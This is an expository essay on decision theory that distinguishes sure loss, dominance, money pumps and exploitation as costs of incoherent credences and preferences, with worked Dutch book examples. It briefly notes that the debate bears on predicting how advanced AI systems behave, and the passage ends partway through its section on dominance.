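# Sure loss, dominance, money pumps and exploitation: four different costs of incoherence

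## Beliefs, preferences and four questions about a loss

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) should choose when it does not know what will happen. The standard answer is that its degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and its choices should maximize expected utility, which is an average of how much it values each possible result, weighted by how likely it thinks that result is. Coherence arguments for both requirements conclude that an agent that violates them will accept bets that lose money whatever happens, choose an option that is worse than another available one, trade its way to a worse position, or be easy for a shrewd opponent to exploit. Vineberg's *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the betting version to a passing remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Since the late 2000s,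 writers on AI risk have used arguments of this kind to predict how advanced AI systems will behave.

### Credences

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is four times as likely as no rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. We can't observe credences directly, so we need some way to link them to behavior. Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, compares the problem to weighing a lump of iron on a balance. Take a bet that pays £1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. For an agent with credence x in rain, the average payoff is x × £1 + (1 − x) × £0, or £x. If the agent cares only about money and values every pound alike, it will buy the bet at any price up to £x and sell it at any price from £x upward. The price at which it will do either is its fair price, from which we can infer its credence. Schwarz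 rejects this as a definition of credence, partly because real people don't value every pound alike, but it is still a useful idealization.

The probability axioms are three conditions on credences:

1. No credence is below 0.
2. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", has credence 1.
3. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the two separate credences.

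Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. By the third axiom their credence in "rain or no rain" should be 1.2, and by the second it should be 1. Their credences are incoherent, which here means they breach the probability axioms. Exactly what is wrong with such a person is less obvious than it looks. The Dutch book theorem gives one answer by matching every such breach with a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

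### Expected utility

Money is a poor measure of what an agent wants. In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described a gamble on a fair coin that pays £2 if the first tails comes on the first toss, £4 if it comes on the second, £8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds £1 to the average payoff, and there are infinitely many possible endings, so the average is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would give all they own to play. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed counting how much the money matters to the player, with each doubling of wealth mattering equally. Schwarz calculates that, on this proposal, a person with £1,000 should pay no more than £10.95 to play. Decision theorists use the term "utilities" for numbers that measure how much outcomes matter to an agent.

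With utilities in hand, the expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s),

where the sum runs over the states s (the complete ways the world might turn out, for the purposes of the decision), Cr(s) is the agent's credence in s, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in s. Briggs, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, applies this to a walker who has a credence of 0.6 in rain. Getting wet has utility 0, carrying an umbrella and staying dry has 5, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in either state. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So the walker should take it.

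If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it. The advice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities, which a ranking of outcomes does not determine.

John von Neumann solved this by looking at preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each; a sure thing is a lottery with one entry. Each walker compares carrying the umbrella for certain with a lottery between the best outcome and the worst. The first walker is indifferent when the chance of the best outcome is one half, since 5 lies halfway from 0 to 10. The second is indifferent when it is one third. Leaving the umbrella gives a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, so the first walker prefers to carry it and the second prefers to leave it. Such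 preferences fix the scale except for its unit and zero point, which are a matter of convention, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### The four axioms

The method fails if preferences are too disorderly. In 1944, von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out how orderly preferences must be, and their conditions are now known as the axioms of expected utility theory. The everyday violations below come from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). To "weakly prefer" X to Y is to prefer X or be indifferent between them, and pX + (1 − p)Z is a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

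**Completeness** requires that, for any lotteries X and Y, the agent weakly prefers X to Y or weakly prefers Y to X. Suppose someone prefers neither an apple nor an orange, and still has no preference when a penny is added to the apple. If they had been indifferent, the penny would have made them prefer the apple. They instead have a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

The **transitivity** axiom requires that an agent who weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also weakly prefers X to Z. Suppose a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers the sweeter cup. They therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. If the drinker instead cares only about taste, they are indifferent between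 one and two and between two and three, but still prefer three to one. This milder case violates transitivity without a cycle of strict preferences.

**Independence** requires that if the agent prefers X to Y, then for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1, it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z. Many people would take $1 million for sure over a one-in-two chance of $3 million, to avoid the risk of getting nothing. Some of them would also take a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since they may get nothing either way. These people violate independence, because the second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both options (two thirds of one half is one third).

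**Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to Y, and Y to qX + (1 − q)Z. Someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any chance of death, however small, for the second bar. No value of p is high enough for them. (Anyone who has crossed a busy road for a snack has arguably accepted such a chance.)

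Schwarz adds a fifth condition, that only the final chances of each prize matter and not the number of rounds it takes to settle them. This condition holds automatically in presentations that define a lottery by its final chances.

### What the theorems leave out

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher expected utility. The agent need not calculate any utilities. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) adopts this "as if" reading for AI systems, because the system's internal workings make no difference when the aim is to predict its behavior.

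If an agent breaks an axiom, the theorem implies only that no utility function represents its preferences in this way. The theorem involves no bookmaker, trade or loss.

The other famous representation theorems also don't identify any cost of incoherence. Leonard Savage derived probabilities from preferences over acts instead of assuming them. In his approach, an agent considers rain more likely than snow if it would rather have a prize depend on rain. His axioms determine a single probability function, but Briggs notes that they require an extensive set of acts, including one that brings total bliss even in states where a meteor has wiped out humanity. Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey let the agent have preferences over all kinds of propositions, including propositions about its own acts. Their theorem determines less, since two probability functions that fit the same preferences can disagree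 about which of two events is more likely. Cox's theorem, named after the physicist Richard Cox, concerns only belief. If degrees of belief meet certain structural conditions, they can be rescaled into probabilities.

So an argument that agents *should* satisfy the axioms needs something more. Schwarz sets out the usual argument for expected utility with the rationality of the axioms as a premise separate from the theorem. Briggs does the same and calls the premise controversial. The philosopher Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" gives a reason to doubt that the axioms are obvious. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each a slightly stronger electric shock than the last, and he can turn the dial up but never down. He gets $10,000 for each step up, and he cannot feel the difference between neighboring settings. It seems reasonable for him to prefer each setting to the one before,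 and also to prefer setting 0 to setting 1,000, where the agony outweighs any amount of money. Together these preferences violate transitivity, and calling transitivity an axiom does not show that they are irrational.

The prospect of a loss might be more persuasive. If his preferences led him to throw away something he values, he would have a reason to revise them even if he did not find the axiom obvious. Bales therefore makes it a separate premise that violators are open to a guaranteed loss, and this premise needs its own argument for each axiom. A few theorems do establish a loss, including the Dutch book theorem for credences and the complete class theorem for decision rules, but neither shows that avoiding a loss requires all four preference axioms.

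### Four questions to put to a cost

Much of the literature treats the possible losses as interchangeable. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, a critic of the AI version of the argument, wrote in 2023 that "exploitation", "money-pumping", "Dutch books" and "dominated strategies" all mean roughly the same thing in this debate, and he used the last to cover them all. That was reasonable for his purpose, because he was denying that the theorems people cite establish any such loss for everyone who fails to maximize expected utility. In general, though, the terms should be kept separate because they describe different losses to the agent.

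Whether a choice leaves someone worse off depends on the baseline for comparison. A shopper who takes a £5 voucher when she could have taken a £10 one is £5 worse off than if she had chosen the other voucher, but better off than if she had abstained, that is, made no bet or trade and kept what she had. The baseline can also be an earlier holding. Someone who swaps a bicycle for a scooter, the scooter for a skateboard, and the skateboard plus £3 for the original bicycle ends up £3 worse off than when they began, even if every swap looked like an improvement.

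It also matters in which states the agent is worse off. For the first walker, leaving the umbrella at home is worse on average and worse in rain, but better in dry weather. A coherence argument cannot use a loss like that, because calling it a mistake assumes that averages are what counts, which is the point in dispute. These arguments therefore look for a loss in every state, or a loss in at least one state with no gain in any other. Vineberg points out that even the "sure" loss in a Dutch book arises only if the parties place and settle the bets.

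Another question is whether the agent's preferences require the losing choice or only permit it. The coffee drinker whose preferences go in a circle prefers each swap on offer, so refusing any one swap, considered on its own, means acting against a preference. The person with the apple and the orange can trade or not. If a loss is only permitted, the agent may be able to avoid it every time without changing any preferences.

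The last question is whether anyone gains from the loss, and what they must know to do so. Nobody in particular gains from the £10 voucher left on the table. A bet needs someone on the other side, and that person must take the correct side. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out that if every bet in a Dutch book is reversed, the agent with incoherent credences wins for sure, so a bookmaker has to know enough about the agent's prices to pick the direction. But the argument fails if the bookmaker knows too much. Anyone can lose to a bettor who has already seen the race, so Gustafsson bars the exploiter from relying on facts about what will happen that the agent doesn't know.

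| Cost | Worse than what? | In which states? | Required or permitted? | Does anyone gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure loss | Abstaining | All | The agent finds each bet acceptable; it may still be free to refuse | Whoever takes the other side, who must know the agent's prices |
| Dominated choice | Another available option | All (strict dominance); at least one, with no state better (weak dominance) | Depends on the agent's preferences or decision rule | Nobody need gain |
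| Money pump | Something the agent could have kept for free | All: the final holding is certainly worse in some respect | Required at each step if the pump is forcing, otherwise only permitted | Usually a trader, who may know no more than the agent about what will happen |
| Exploitation | What the agent would have had without the other party's offers | Varies; the loss may be certain or only average | Either | Yes, by definition; the other party must know enough to choose its offers |

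## Sure loss: losing whatever happens

Take again an agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow (A) and 0.6 in no rain (not-A). If its fair prices match its credences, it will pay £0.60 for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another £0.60 for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent spends £1.20 to get £1 back. It loses £0.20 whether or not it rains, when it could have lost nothing by buying neither ticket.

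By itself, the first ticket makes a profit of £0.40 if it rains, and the second makes the same profit if it stays dry. Only the pair loses whatever happens, so a test for this fault has to cover sets of bets.

### De Finetti's criterion and the Dutch book theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti supplied such a test in 1937. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be propositions, and let pᵢ be the agent's fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if Eᵢ is true. A bookmaker chooses a number of tickets bᵢ for each proposition, positive if the agent is to buy them and negative if it is to sell. In state s the agent's total payoff is

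G(s) = Σ bᵢ × (Eᵢ(s) − pᵢ),

where Eᵢ(s) is 1 if Eᵢ is true in s and 0 if it is false. The prices are coherent in de Finetti's sense if no finite choice of the numbers bᵢ makes G(s) negative in every state. The 0.6/0.6 agent fails: with one ticket of each kind, G = (1 − 0.6) + (0 − 0.6) = −0.2, rain or shine.

De Finetti proved that prices pass this test if and only if some probability function agrees with all of them. The agent need not have a price for everything. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in A and no opinion about not-A passes, because many probability functions assign 0.6 to A. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) treats de Finetti's theorem and the fundamental theorem of asset pricing as the same mathematical fact, applied to beliefs in the first case and to market prices in the second.

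We can picture the theorem by plotting the price of the rain ticket on one axis and the price of the dry ticket on the other. Tomorrow the two tickets will be worth either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the probability functions are the points on the straight line between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line. With more propositions, the line becomes a solid with flat faces, and a flat wall can always be placed between such a solid and a point outside it. The tilt of the wall determines how many of each ticket the Dutch book contains.

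The usual proof takes the axioms one at a time. An agent with a negative price for a ticket will pay someone to take it, and may also have to pay out on it. An agent that prices a ticket on a tautology at £0.90 will sell it for that amount and must then pay out £1. If its price is £1.10, it will buy the ticket and get only £1 back.

If an agent's prices violate additivity, three bets are enough to guarantee a loss. Let H₁ and H₂ be propositions that cannot both be true, and let the agent's prices be q₁ for H₁, q₂ for H₂, and r for "H₁ or H₂". Suppose r is less than q₁ + q₂. The agent buys a ticket on H₁ and a ticket on H₂, and sells a ticket on "H₁ or H₂", which leaves it down by q₁ + q₂ − r. If H₁ is true, it collects £1 on the first ticket and pays £1 on the one it sold. If H₂ is true, it collects £1 on the second ticket and again pays £1 on the one it sold. If neither is true, no ticket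 pays. The agent therefore loses q₁ + q₂ − r in every state. If r is greater than q₁ + q₂, reversing all three trades gives a sure loss of r − q₁ − q₂.

In the running example, H₁ is A and H₂ is not-A. The agent sells the ticket on "A or not-A" for £1 and pays out £1 on it, so the sale nets to zero and only the two purchases at £0.60 affect the agent's total.

Sure loss would be a poor reason to obey the axioms if agents who obeyed them could suffer it too. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if prices obey the probability axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices loses in every state. By the agent's own probabilities, a ticket bought at price p has an average net payoff of p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−p) = 0. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so any finite set of such bets also averages zero. If the total were negative in every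 state, its average would be negative, so the bets cannot lose in every state.

Whether a loss counts as sure depends on which states "every state" covers. Hájek points out that a bet against water being H₂O loses in every possible world, yet it was once reasonable to have some doubt that water is H₂O. Vineberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports a suggestion by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that the loss should hold in every world that is possible for all the agent knows. By that standard, an early chemist who had such doubts and took the bet does not face a sure loss, but the 0.6/0.6 agent does.

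### A book against changing credences the wrong way

An agent can have coherent credences today and tomorrow and still face a sure loss because of how it changes them. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, an agent that learns E and nothing more should set its new credence in A to its old credence in A given E, which is Cr(A and E) / Cr(E). The philosopher David Lewis devised a set of bets that guarantees a loss for agents who plan to update any other way.

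Let E be the proposition that the barometer falls tonight. The agent's credence in E is 0.5, and its credence in rain given E is 0.8, so its credence in "A and E" is 0.4. But it plans, if the barometer falls, to adopt a credence of only 0.6 in rain. Tonight the bookmaker sells it three tickets:

1. A ticket that pays £1 if A and E are both true, for £0.40.
2. A ticket that pays £0.80 if E is false, for £0.80 × 0.5 = £0.40.
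3. A ticket that pays £0.20 if E is true, for £0.20 × 0.5 = £0.10.

If the barometer doesn't fall, the betting stops. If it does, the bookmaker buys a fourth ticket from the agent at the agent's new price of £0.60. This ticket pays £1 if it rains.

| Agent's net payoff | E false | E true, rain | E true, no rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | −£0.40 | +£0.60 | −£0.40 |
| Ticket 2 | +£0.40 | −£0.40 | −£0.40 |
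| Ticket 3 | −£0.10 | +£0.10 | +£0.10 |
| Ticket 4 (sold) | no bet | −£0.40 | +£0.60 |
| Total | −£0.10 | −£0.10 | −£0.10 |

Tickets 1 and 2 together amount to buying a £1 ticket on rain for £0.80, with a full refund if the barometer does not move. With ticket 4, the agent sells that ticket back for £0.60, losing £0.20, but only if E is true. Ticket 3 spreads this loss so that the agent loses the same amount whether or not E is true. In general, the agent loses [Cr(A given E) − new credence in A] × Cr(E). If the new credence is too high instead of too low, the bookmaker reverses every bet. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that an agent who conditionalizes is safe from such a strategy.

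The book works only against an agent who plans how to update. The bookmaker has to know tonight what the new credence will be to set the size of ticket 3, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that no strategy guarantees a profit from an agent who has no fixed rule and arrives at an unexpected credence. The possible pieces of evidence must also be mutually exclusive. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow showed that even conditionalizers can lose if the pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose someone rolls a die and will tell the agent either "four or less" or "three or more", choosing freely when both are true. The agent's credence in "three or four" is one third now, and conditionalizing on either announcement will raise it to one half. A bookmaker can buy a £1 ticket on "three or four" from the agent today for a third of a pound and sell it back tomorrow for half a pound. So Lewis's book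 supports a narrower rule than it first seems to, which is that an agent should not *plan* to depart from conditionalization when the evidence will come from a list of mutually exclusive possibilities.

### From the theorem to an argument

The theorems concern prices and totals, and irrationality does not appear in them. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, lays out what else the argument needs. It has three premises:

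1. **Ramsey's Thesis.** An agent with credence c in a proposition is rationally required to pay any price below c × £S for a ticket that pays £S if the proposition is true, and to refuse any price above that. At exactly c × £S it may do either.
2. **The Dutch book theorem.** If credences breach the probability axioms, there is a set of tickets that Ramsey's Thesis requires the agent to buy and whose total price is more than they can possibly pay.
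3. **The Domination Thesis.** Credences are irrational if they require a series of choices that is certain to leave the agent worse off than another series, such as refusing every ticket.

Anyone who accepts all three must conclude that credences should obey the axioms. For this argument, Pettigrew assumes that the agent values every pound equally.

Dutch books also vary in severity. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the grades that Pettigrew used in a later book. Exploitability is "strong" if the agent's credences require each bet. At £0.60 a ticket, the 0.6/0.6 agent may buy or refuse. At £0.59 it must buy, and it then pays £1.18 for £1, a sure loss of £0.18. A bookmaker can improve the prices of any finite Dutch book in this way, because the agent's definite loss leaves room for a small discount. For bets on credences, then, the difference between a permitted and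 a required loss is only pennies, which will not be true of preferences. Another grade separates finite books from countable ones, which have a bet for every whole number. Exploitability is "full" if the total is negative in every outcome. Hájek describes a weaker case, the semi-Dutch book, which can break even but can never win. For example, an agent can have a credence of 1 in rain without breaking any of the axioms, and it will then pay £1 for a ticket worth £1 if it rains. It gets its money back if it rains and loses the £1 if it doesn't.

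### The same prices also guarantee a gain

Reversing the bets in a Dutch book gives the agent a sure gain, here £0.20 if it sells both tickets at £0.60 each. Hájek used this to construct a parody, the Czech book argument, which concludes that everyone ought to violate the axioms because agents who violate them can make a sure gain at their fair prices and agents who obey them cannot. If the possibility of a sure loss counts against incoherent credences, it is hard to see why the possibility of a sure gain doesn't count in their favour.

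Hájek's repair widens the set of acceptable bets to include those at better than the agent's fair price, since any sensible agent would accept these too. An agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 will buy both tickets at £0.40 each and make a sure £0.20. Once we count favorable bets as well as fair ones, any agent can make a sure gain, but only agents that violate the axioms can suffer a sure loss from a finite set of bets.

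The repair answers the parody, but an agent that expects to meet only generous bookmakers still has no practical reason to change its prices.

### An agent that won't buy the tickets

The agent can also refuse the second ticket, since it may notice that the pair costs £1.20 and returns £1. Ramsey's Thesis fixes a price only for each ticket separately, so the argument also needs what Hájek calls the package principle, that the value of a collection of bets is the sum of their separate values. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) therefore splits the first premise into one part for the price of a single bet and another for the price of a book of bets.

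The package principle is often false of money. Vineberg imagines a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He would risk $2 on either of two wagers, but not on both, because then he might have to walk home. Stating the bets in units of utility removes this problem, but Hájek notes that the usual way to define utilities is through a representation theorem. An agent that meets the conditions of such a theorem already has probabilistic credences, so the Dutch book argument becomes redundant.

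Some defenders consider agents who cannot refuse bets. If an agent must post prices, and a profit-seeking opponent then chooses which side of each bet to take, posting prices that violate the axioms is plainly a mistake. But Vineberg shows that this result concerns posted prices, which can differ from credences. Suppose the agent must price a statement that it knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. A credence of one half seems sensible. Posting a price of one half guarantees a loss against an opponent who knows the answer, while guessing 0 or 1 might avoid one. That gives the agent a reason to post the guess as its price, but no reason to believe it.

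### Hedden's objection

A deeper objection is that the 0.6/0.6 agent might not want the tickets in the first place. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that an agent should evaluate a bet as it evaluates any other act, by weighting each possible payoff by its credence. Buying the rain ticket for £0.60 then scores

0.6 × £0.40 + 0.6 × (−£0.60) = −£0.12,

and abstaining scores zero. So the agent declines. The price at which buying and selling both score zero is Cr(A) / (Cr(A) + Cr(not-A)), which here is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. At £0.50 each, the two tickets cost £1 and return £1. Fair prices match credences only if the credences in a proposition and its negation already add up to 1, and that is part of what the Dutch book argument was supposed to establish.

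Hedden also found an agent whose credences breach the axioms but who accepts no Dutch book. There are three possible worlds. The agent has a credence of 0.7 in being in world 1, 0.8 in being in world 1 or 2, 0.8 in being in world 1 or 3, and 0.9 in being in one of the three. Its credence in every other proposition is 0. These credences breach the axioms because 0.7 for world 1 and 0 for world 2 should add up to 0.7 for world 1 or 2, not 0.8. But every proposition that is true in world 1 has a positive credence, and its negation has a credence of 0. If a bet loses money in world 1, the agent therefore gives its loss positive weight and its gain no weight, and refuses it. Since the agent never accepts a bet that loses in world 1, it never accepts a set of bets that loses in every world.

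Pettigrew has two replies. One is to let an agent with incoherent credences follow either Ramsey's Thesis or expected utility. The 0.6/0.6 agent then *may* buy both tickets, and a stronger third premise condemns credences that merely permit a sure loss. Intuition does not settle which guide is better. Under Ramsey's Thesis, someone with a credence of 0.99 in a proposition and 0.99 in its negation would pay £98 for a ticket worth £100 or nothing, which looks foolish when both results seem equally likely. But suppose two people both have a credence of 0 in no rain, while one has a credence of 0.01 in rain and the other 0.99. Expected utility requires both to pay any price below £100 for a £100 ticket on rain, yet surely the first may refuse.

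The other reply abandons books and keeps expected utility. Suppose Hedden's agent must choose between an option worth 78, 77 and 77 in the three worlds and another worth 74, 74 and 75. The first is better in every world, but the agent scores it at 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 and the second at 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2, so it picks the second. The 0.6/0.6 agent also picks a worse option if its credence in tautologies is 1. It values £1.10 in cash at £1.10, but it values a ticket that pays £1.00 if it rains and £1.01 if it doesn't at 0.6 × £1.00 + 0.6 × £1.01 = £1.206. It therefore chooses the ticket over the cash, although the ticket is worth less in every state.

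Pettigrew proves that expected utility always ranks an option above any that is worse in every state if and only if the credences are a probability function multiplied by some constant above 0 and no greater than 1. This covers every breach of the axioms except uniformly shrunken credences, such as 0.3 in rain, 0.3 in no rain and 0.6 in "rain or no rain". For those he relies on Ramsey's Thesis, but only for bets on a proposition whose negation has a credence of 0. The reply is good, but it establishes a different cost from sure loss, because the agent ends up with less than it could have had but not necessarily less than it started with.

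### The loss as a symptom

Many defenders of the argument never cared much about the money. Ramsey wrote that if someone broke the laws of probability, their choices "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". The 0.6/0.6 agent values a certain £1 at £1 when it comes as a coin, but at £1.20 when it comes as a rain ticket and a dry ticket. Skyrms takes this double valuation to be the real fault, and the bookmaker's profit to be a vivid illustration of it.

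Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, objects that this still puts the fault in the agent's preferences. A creature with beliefs but no preferences would never value a bet, yet its beliefs would still be defective if it thought "rain" more likely than "rain or snow". Christensen proposes instead that a credence "sanctions as fair" certain odds, whether or not the agent would ever bet at them. Beliefs are defective if they sanction odds that anyone could show in advance to guarantee a loss. Vineberg replies that beliefs sanction bets only together with some view of what the payoffs are worth, so Christensen's account still depends on preferences. The charge of double valuation also does not fit every breach. Someone who is 90% confident that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and has not heard that it has been proved, has not obviously given one thing two different values.

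Lewis's Dutch book is harder to read in this way, because its bets are fair by the agent's credences at two different times. Hájek reports Christensen's comparison with a husband and wife who disagree. A bookmaker can profit from the couple, though neither need be irrational. Skyrms answers that the argument targets the agent's plan, which the agent holds at a single time.

If the loss is only a symptom of incoherence, it no longer matters that the agent can refuse to bet or may never meet a bookmaker. But then the argument gives no reason to expect that the agent will lose anything.

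### Coherent agents can lose for sure too

Kemeny and Lehman's result covers only finite sets of bets. The philosopher Vann McGee constructed an infinite series of bets on a fair coin that is tossed until it lands tails. An agent with impeccable credences judges each bet favorable, but together the bets lose £1 whatever happens.

- Bet 1 loses £1 if the first toss is heads and wins £3 if it is tails.
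- Bet 2 loses £4 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and wins £12 if it comes on toss 2.
- Bet 3 loses £12 if the first tails comes on toss 2 and wins £32 if it comes on toss 3.
- Bet 4 loses £32 if the first tails comes on toss 3 and wins £80 if it comes on toss 4.

In any other case bets 2, 3 and 4 are off. The series continues, with bet n + 1 losing what bet n would have won. Each bet is worth £1 on average: ½ × £3 − ½ × £1 for bet 1, ¼ × £12 − ½ × £4 for bet 2, and ⅛ × £32 − ¼ × £12 for bet 3.

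| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Later bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +£3 | −£4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −£1 |
| Toss 2 | −£1 | +£12 | −£12 | 0 | 0 | −£1 |
| Toss 3 | −£1 | 0 | +£32 | −£32 | 0 | −£1 |
| Toss 4 | −£1 | 0 | 0 | +£80 | −£80 | −£1 |
| Never | −£1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −£1 |

Pettigrew concluded that being open to a countable book is not a sign of irrationality, since nobody's credences about a fair coin could be better than these. That conclusion casts doubt on the Dutch book argument for countable additivity, which extends the third axiom to infinitely many propositions. The only books against an agent who breaks countable additivity but obeys the ordinary axioms are infinite. Imagine a lottery with a ticket for every whole number, and an agent who is certain that some ticket will win but has a credence of 0 in each one. The agent pays £1 for a bet that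 returns £1 if any ticket wins. For each ticket, it also gives away a bet that pays £1 if that ticket wins. Whichever ticket wins, the agent collects £1 on the first bet and pays out £1 on the winning ticket, so it loses the £1 it paid at the start.

Lopez-Wild argues that we can keep this book and reject McGee's. Lopez-Wild would count only infinite sets of bets that "converge in mean", meaning that the average payoff of the first n bets approaches the average payoff of the whole set as n grows. McGee's bets fail this test because the agent's average payoff after n bets is £n, which grows without limit, while the average for the whole series is −£1. They also need unlimited money, since the possible winnings keep growing.

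This test is difficult to apply to the lottery, because the averages don't converge to the right value there either. By the agent's own credences, the bet on the whole lottery together with any finite number of the single-ticket bets is worth nothing on average, but the complete set is worth −£1. An earlier theorem by the statistician David Freedman, which Lopez-Wild builds on, has a condition that does separate the two cases. It requires the running total to stay within the same fixed limits at every stage and in every state. The lottery agent's running total stays between −£1 and £1, while McGee's is unbounded. Under this condition, the argument for countable additivity survives, but coherent agents still face sure losses from the infinite books that the condition excludes.

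### How little it takes to avoid a sure loss

The Dutch book theorem constrains credences but not preferences among outcomes. The coffee drinker with cyclic preferences can still have coherent credences about the weather, and no set of bets on rain will produce a loss from those preferences.

Nor does an agent need exact credences to be safe. De Finetti assumed one price for both buying and selling. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) describes the generalization to agents with a lower price for buying and a higher one for selling, and observes that such agents bet more cautiously, so they are safe wherever agents with exact probabilities are. Consider an agent that regards any chance of rain from 0.4 to 0.6 as possible. It will certainly buy either £1 ticket at £0.40 and certainly sell either at £0.60. In between, its opinions do not settle the matter, and it needs some further rule.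 Decision theorists have proposed several:

- **Γ-maximin** (gamma-maximin) chooses the option whose lowest expected utility, over all the probabilities in the set, is highest.
- **Maximality** rules out an option only if some one alternative has a higher expected utility on every probability in the set.
- **E-admissibility**, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, allows an option only if at least one probability in the set gives it the highest expected utility of all those available.

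These rules can disagree. Suppose the agent is offered a free choice between a £1 rain ticket, a £1 dry ticket and £0.45 in cash. Γ-maximin selects the cash, because either ticket might be worth only £0.40. E-admissibility rules out the cash, because whatever the chance of rain, one of the tickets is worth at least £0.50. Maximality permits all three, because none of them beats another across the whole range.

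Maximality, E-admissibility and Γ-maximin never select a package that loses in every state when the agent could abstain, because such a package has negative expected utility on every probability in the set and abstaining has zero. Yet none of these rules is expected-utility maximization. Under maximality and E-admissibility, the agent has no preference between the rain ticket and £0.50, and adding a penny to either doesn't create one. This is a preferential gap, which violates completeness. Γ-maximin violates independence. Under it, the agent prefers a rain ticket plus a penny to a dry ticket, because their lowest expected values are £0.41 and £0.40. Independence then requires the agent to prefer the rain ticket plus a penny to a fair coin toss between the two prizes. But the agent prefers the toss, because it is worth £0.505 whatever the chance of rain.

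Sure loss is harder to avoid when bets arrive one at a time. A Γ-maximin agent still avoids it, because it accepts a bet only if no probability in its set makes the bet unfavorable. On any one of those probabilities, say 0.5, every accepted bet averages at least zero, so the total does too and cannot be negative in every state. The other two rules permit a sure loss. An agent that follows them may buy the rain ticket at £0.60, because the chance of rain might be 0.6, and then buy the dry ticket at £0.60, because the chance of rain might be 0.4. If it buys both, it loses £0.20 for sure, as the 0.6/0.6 agent does. But it is free to refuse either ticket, and it will never have a sure loss if it picks one probability from its set and accepts only bets that are acceptable on that probability.

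Γ-maximin's caution can make the agent miss a sure gain. Suppose a seller offers it the rain ticket for £0.45 and then, separately, the dry ticket for £0.45. The agent refuses both because each might be worth only £0.40. It loses nothing, but buying both would have cost £0.90 and returned £1 whatever the weather.

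## Dominance: choosing what another option beats

An agent that refuses both weather tickets at £0.45 each loses nothing, but it would have done better in every state by buying the pair. Buying the pair therefore dominates refusing both. To test for dominance, we compare the agent's choice with its other options and ignore what it had beforehand.

The relation comes in three strengths:

- One option **weakly dominates** another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.
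- It **strictly dominates** the other if it is better in every state.
- It **uniformly strictly dominates** the other if it is better in every state and the margin never falls below some fixed positive amount.

When there are finitely many states, strict dominance is always uniform, because the smallest of finitely many positive margins is positive.

Authors use these words differently, and "strict" is the most confusing. Seidenfeld (2015), in *Three degrees of Imprecise Probability [IP] Theory*, uses "strict" for weak dominance and "simple" for strict dominance. Thornley's 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems* also calls an option "strictly dominated" when another is better in some circumstances and worse in none, which is weak dominance. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, use "strong" for strict dominance and define "weak"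 so broadly that every forecast weakly dominates itself. Statisticians call an option admissible if no available option weakly dominates it.

### Fair bets that abstaining beats

In the semi-Dutch book described earlier, an agent that is certain of rain pays £1 for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains. The agent breaks even if it rains and loses £1 if it doesn't, so abstaining weakly dominates buying the ticket. Seidenfeld uses a bet of this kind to show that prices can meet de Finetti's criterion and still permit a weakly dominated choice.

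In 1955 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed a more demanding test, called strict coherence. Prices pass it if abstaining does not even weakly dominate any finite set of bets at those prices. Shimony proved that prices are strictly coherent exactly when they are regular, meaning that the agent gives credence 0 only to propositions that are false in every state.

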